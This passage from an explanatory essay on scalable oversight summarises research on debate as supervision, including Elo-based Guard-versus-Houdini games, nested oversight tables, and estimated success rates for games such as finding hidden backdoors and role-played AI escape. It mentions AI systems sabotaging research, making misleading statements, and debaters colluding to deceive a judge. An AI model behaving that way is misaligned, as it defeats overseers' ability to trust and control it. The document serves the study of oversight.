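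Yudelson and colleagues also point out that repeated sabotage can gradually distort a whole field even if each sabotaged paper does little damage. A setting that looks low-stakes when a developer considers one paper at a time can therefore be dangerous over several years. Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar risk from statements that are misleading but not false.

### Wider gaps in ability

Tests also use debaters that are more capable than the judge by a particular amount, and future systems may be ahead by much more. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how the size of this gap affects supervision. It treats supervision as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to escape it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.

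They rated AI models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If G is the Guard's score at a game and H is the Houdini's, then

probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Houdini with a 400-point advantage therefore wins about ten games out of eleven. The researchers scored each model separately in the two roles and compared these scores with its general ability, measured by a public ranking based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers.

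On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging, and the researchers expected it because the debaters oppose each other. Results were similar on two other collections, but on a fourth, more capable models were not much better in either role.

Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard, but the Guard has to win all of them. Suppose game scores rise point for point with general ability, the gap to be covered is 400 points, and a Guard would have a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability:

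| Number of steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance of winning every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work better here than one or four. Without the Guard's initial advantage, dividing the gap into two steps would lower the success rate from 9% to 6%.

For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates in the games they tested:

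| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| A role-played attempt by an AI system to escape its developer | 9.4% |

The reported rates fall further when the system under supervision is stronger. Debate did best by a wide margin, but its estimated rate is still close to 50%. That estimate is for the whole process of supervision, not the accuracy of a single verdict.

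The estimates depend on straight lines fitted to models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026. The trends may not stay linear at higher levels of ability. The experiments also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, and the researchers warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. If they did, we would lose the main reason to expect stronger debaters to cancel each other out.

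Buhl and colleagues avoid the largest gaps by assuming that their system isn't extremely superhuman. People disagree about how far anyone could go beyond that. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who helped write the safety case, publicly debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published a record of the debate, *Transcript*, that November. The two began by taking turns stating beliefs, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed.

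Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment (aligning AI systems far more capable than people) to be beyond current human institutions or similar ones. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is partly about institutions, so a better protocol wouldn't be enough to refute it. A developer could have a sound safety case and then skip a round of retraining or ignore a failed check. Buhl and colleagues also list this risk and suggest that developers commit to having outsiders regularly verify that they are following their own procedure.
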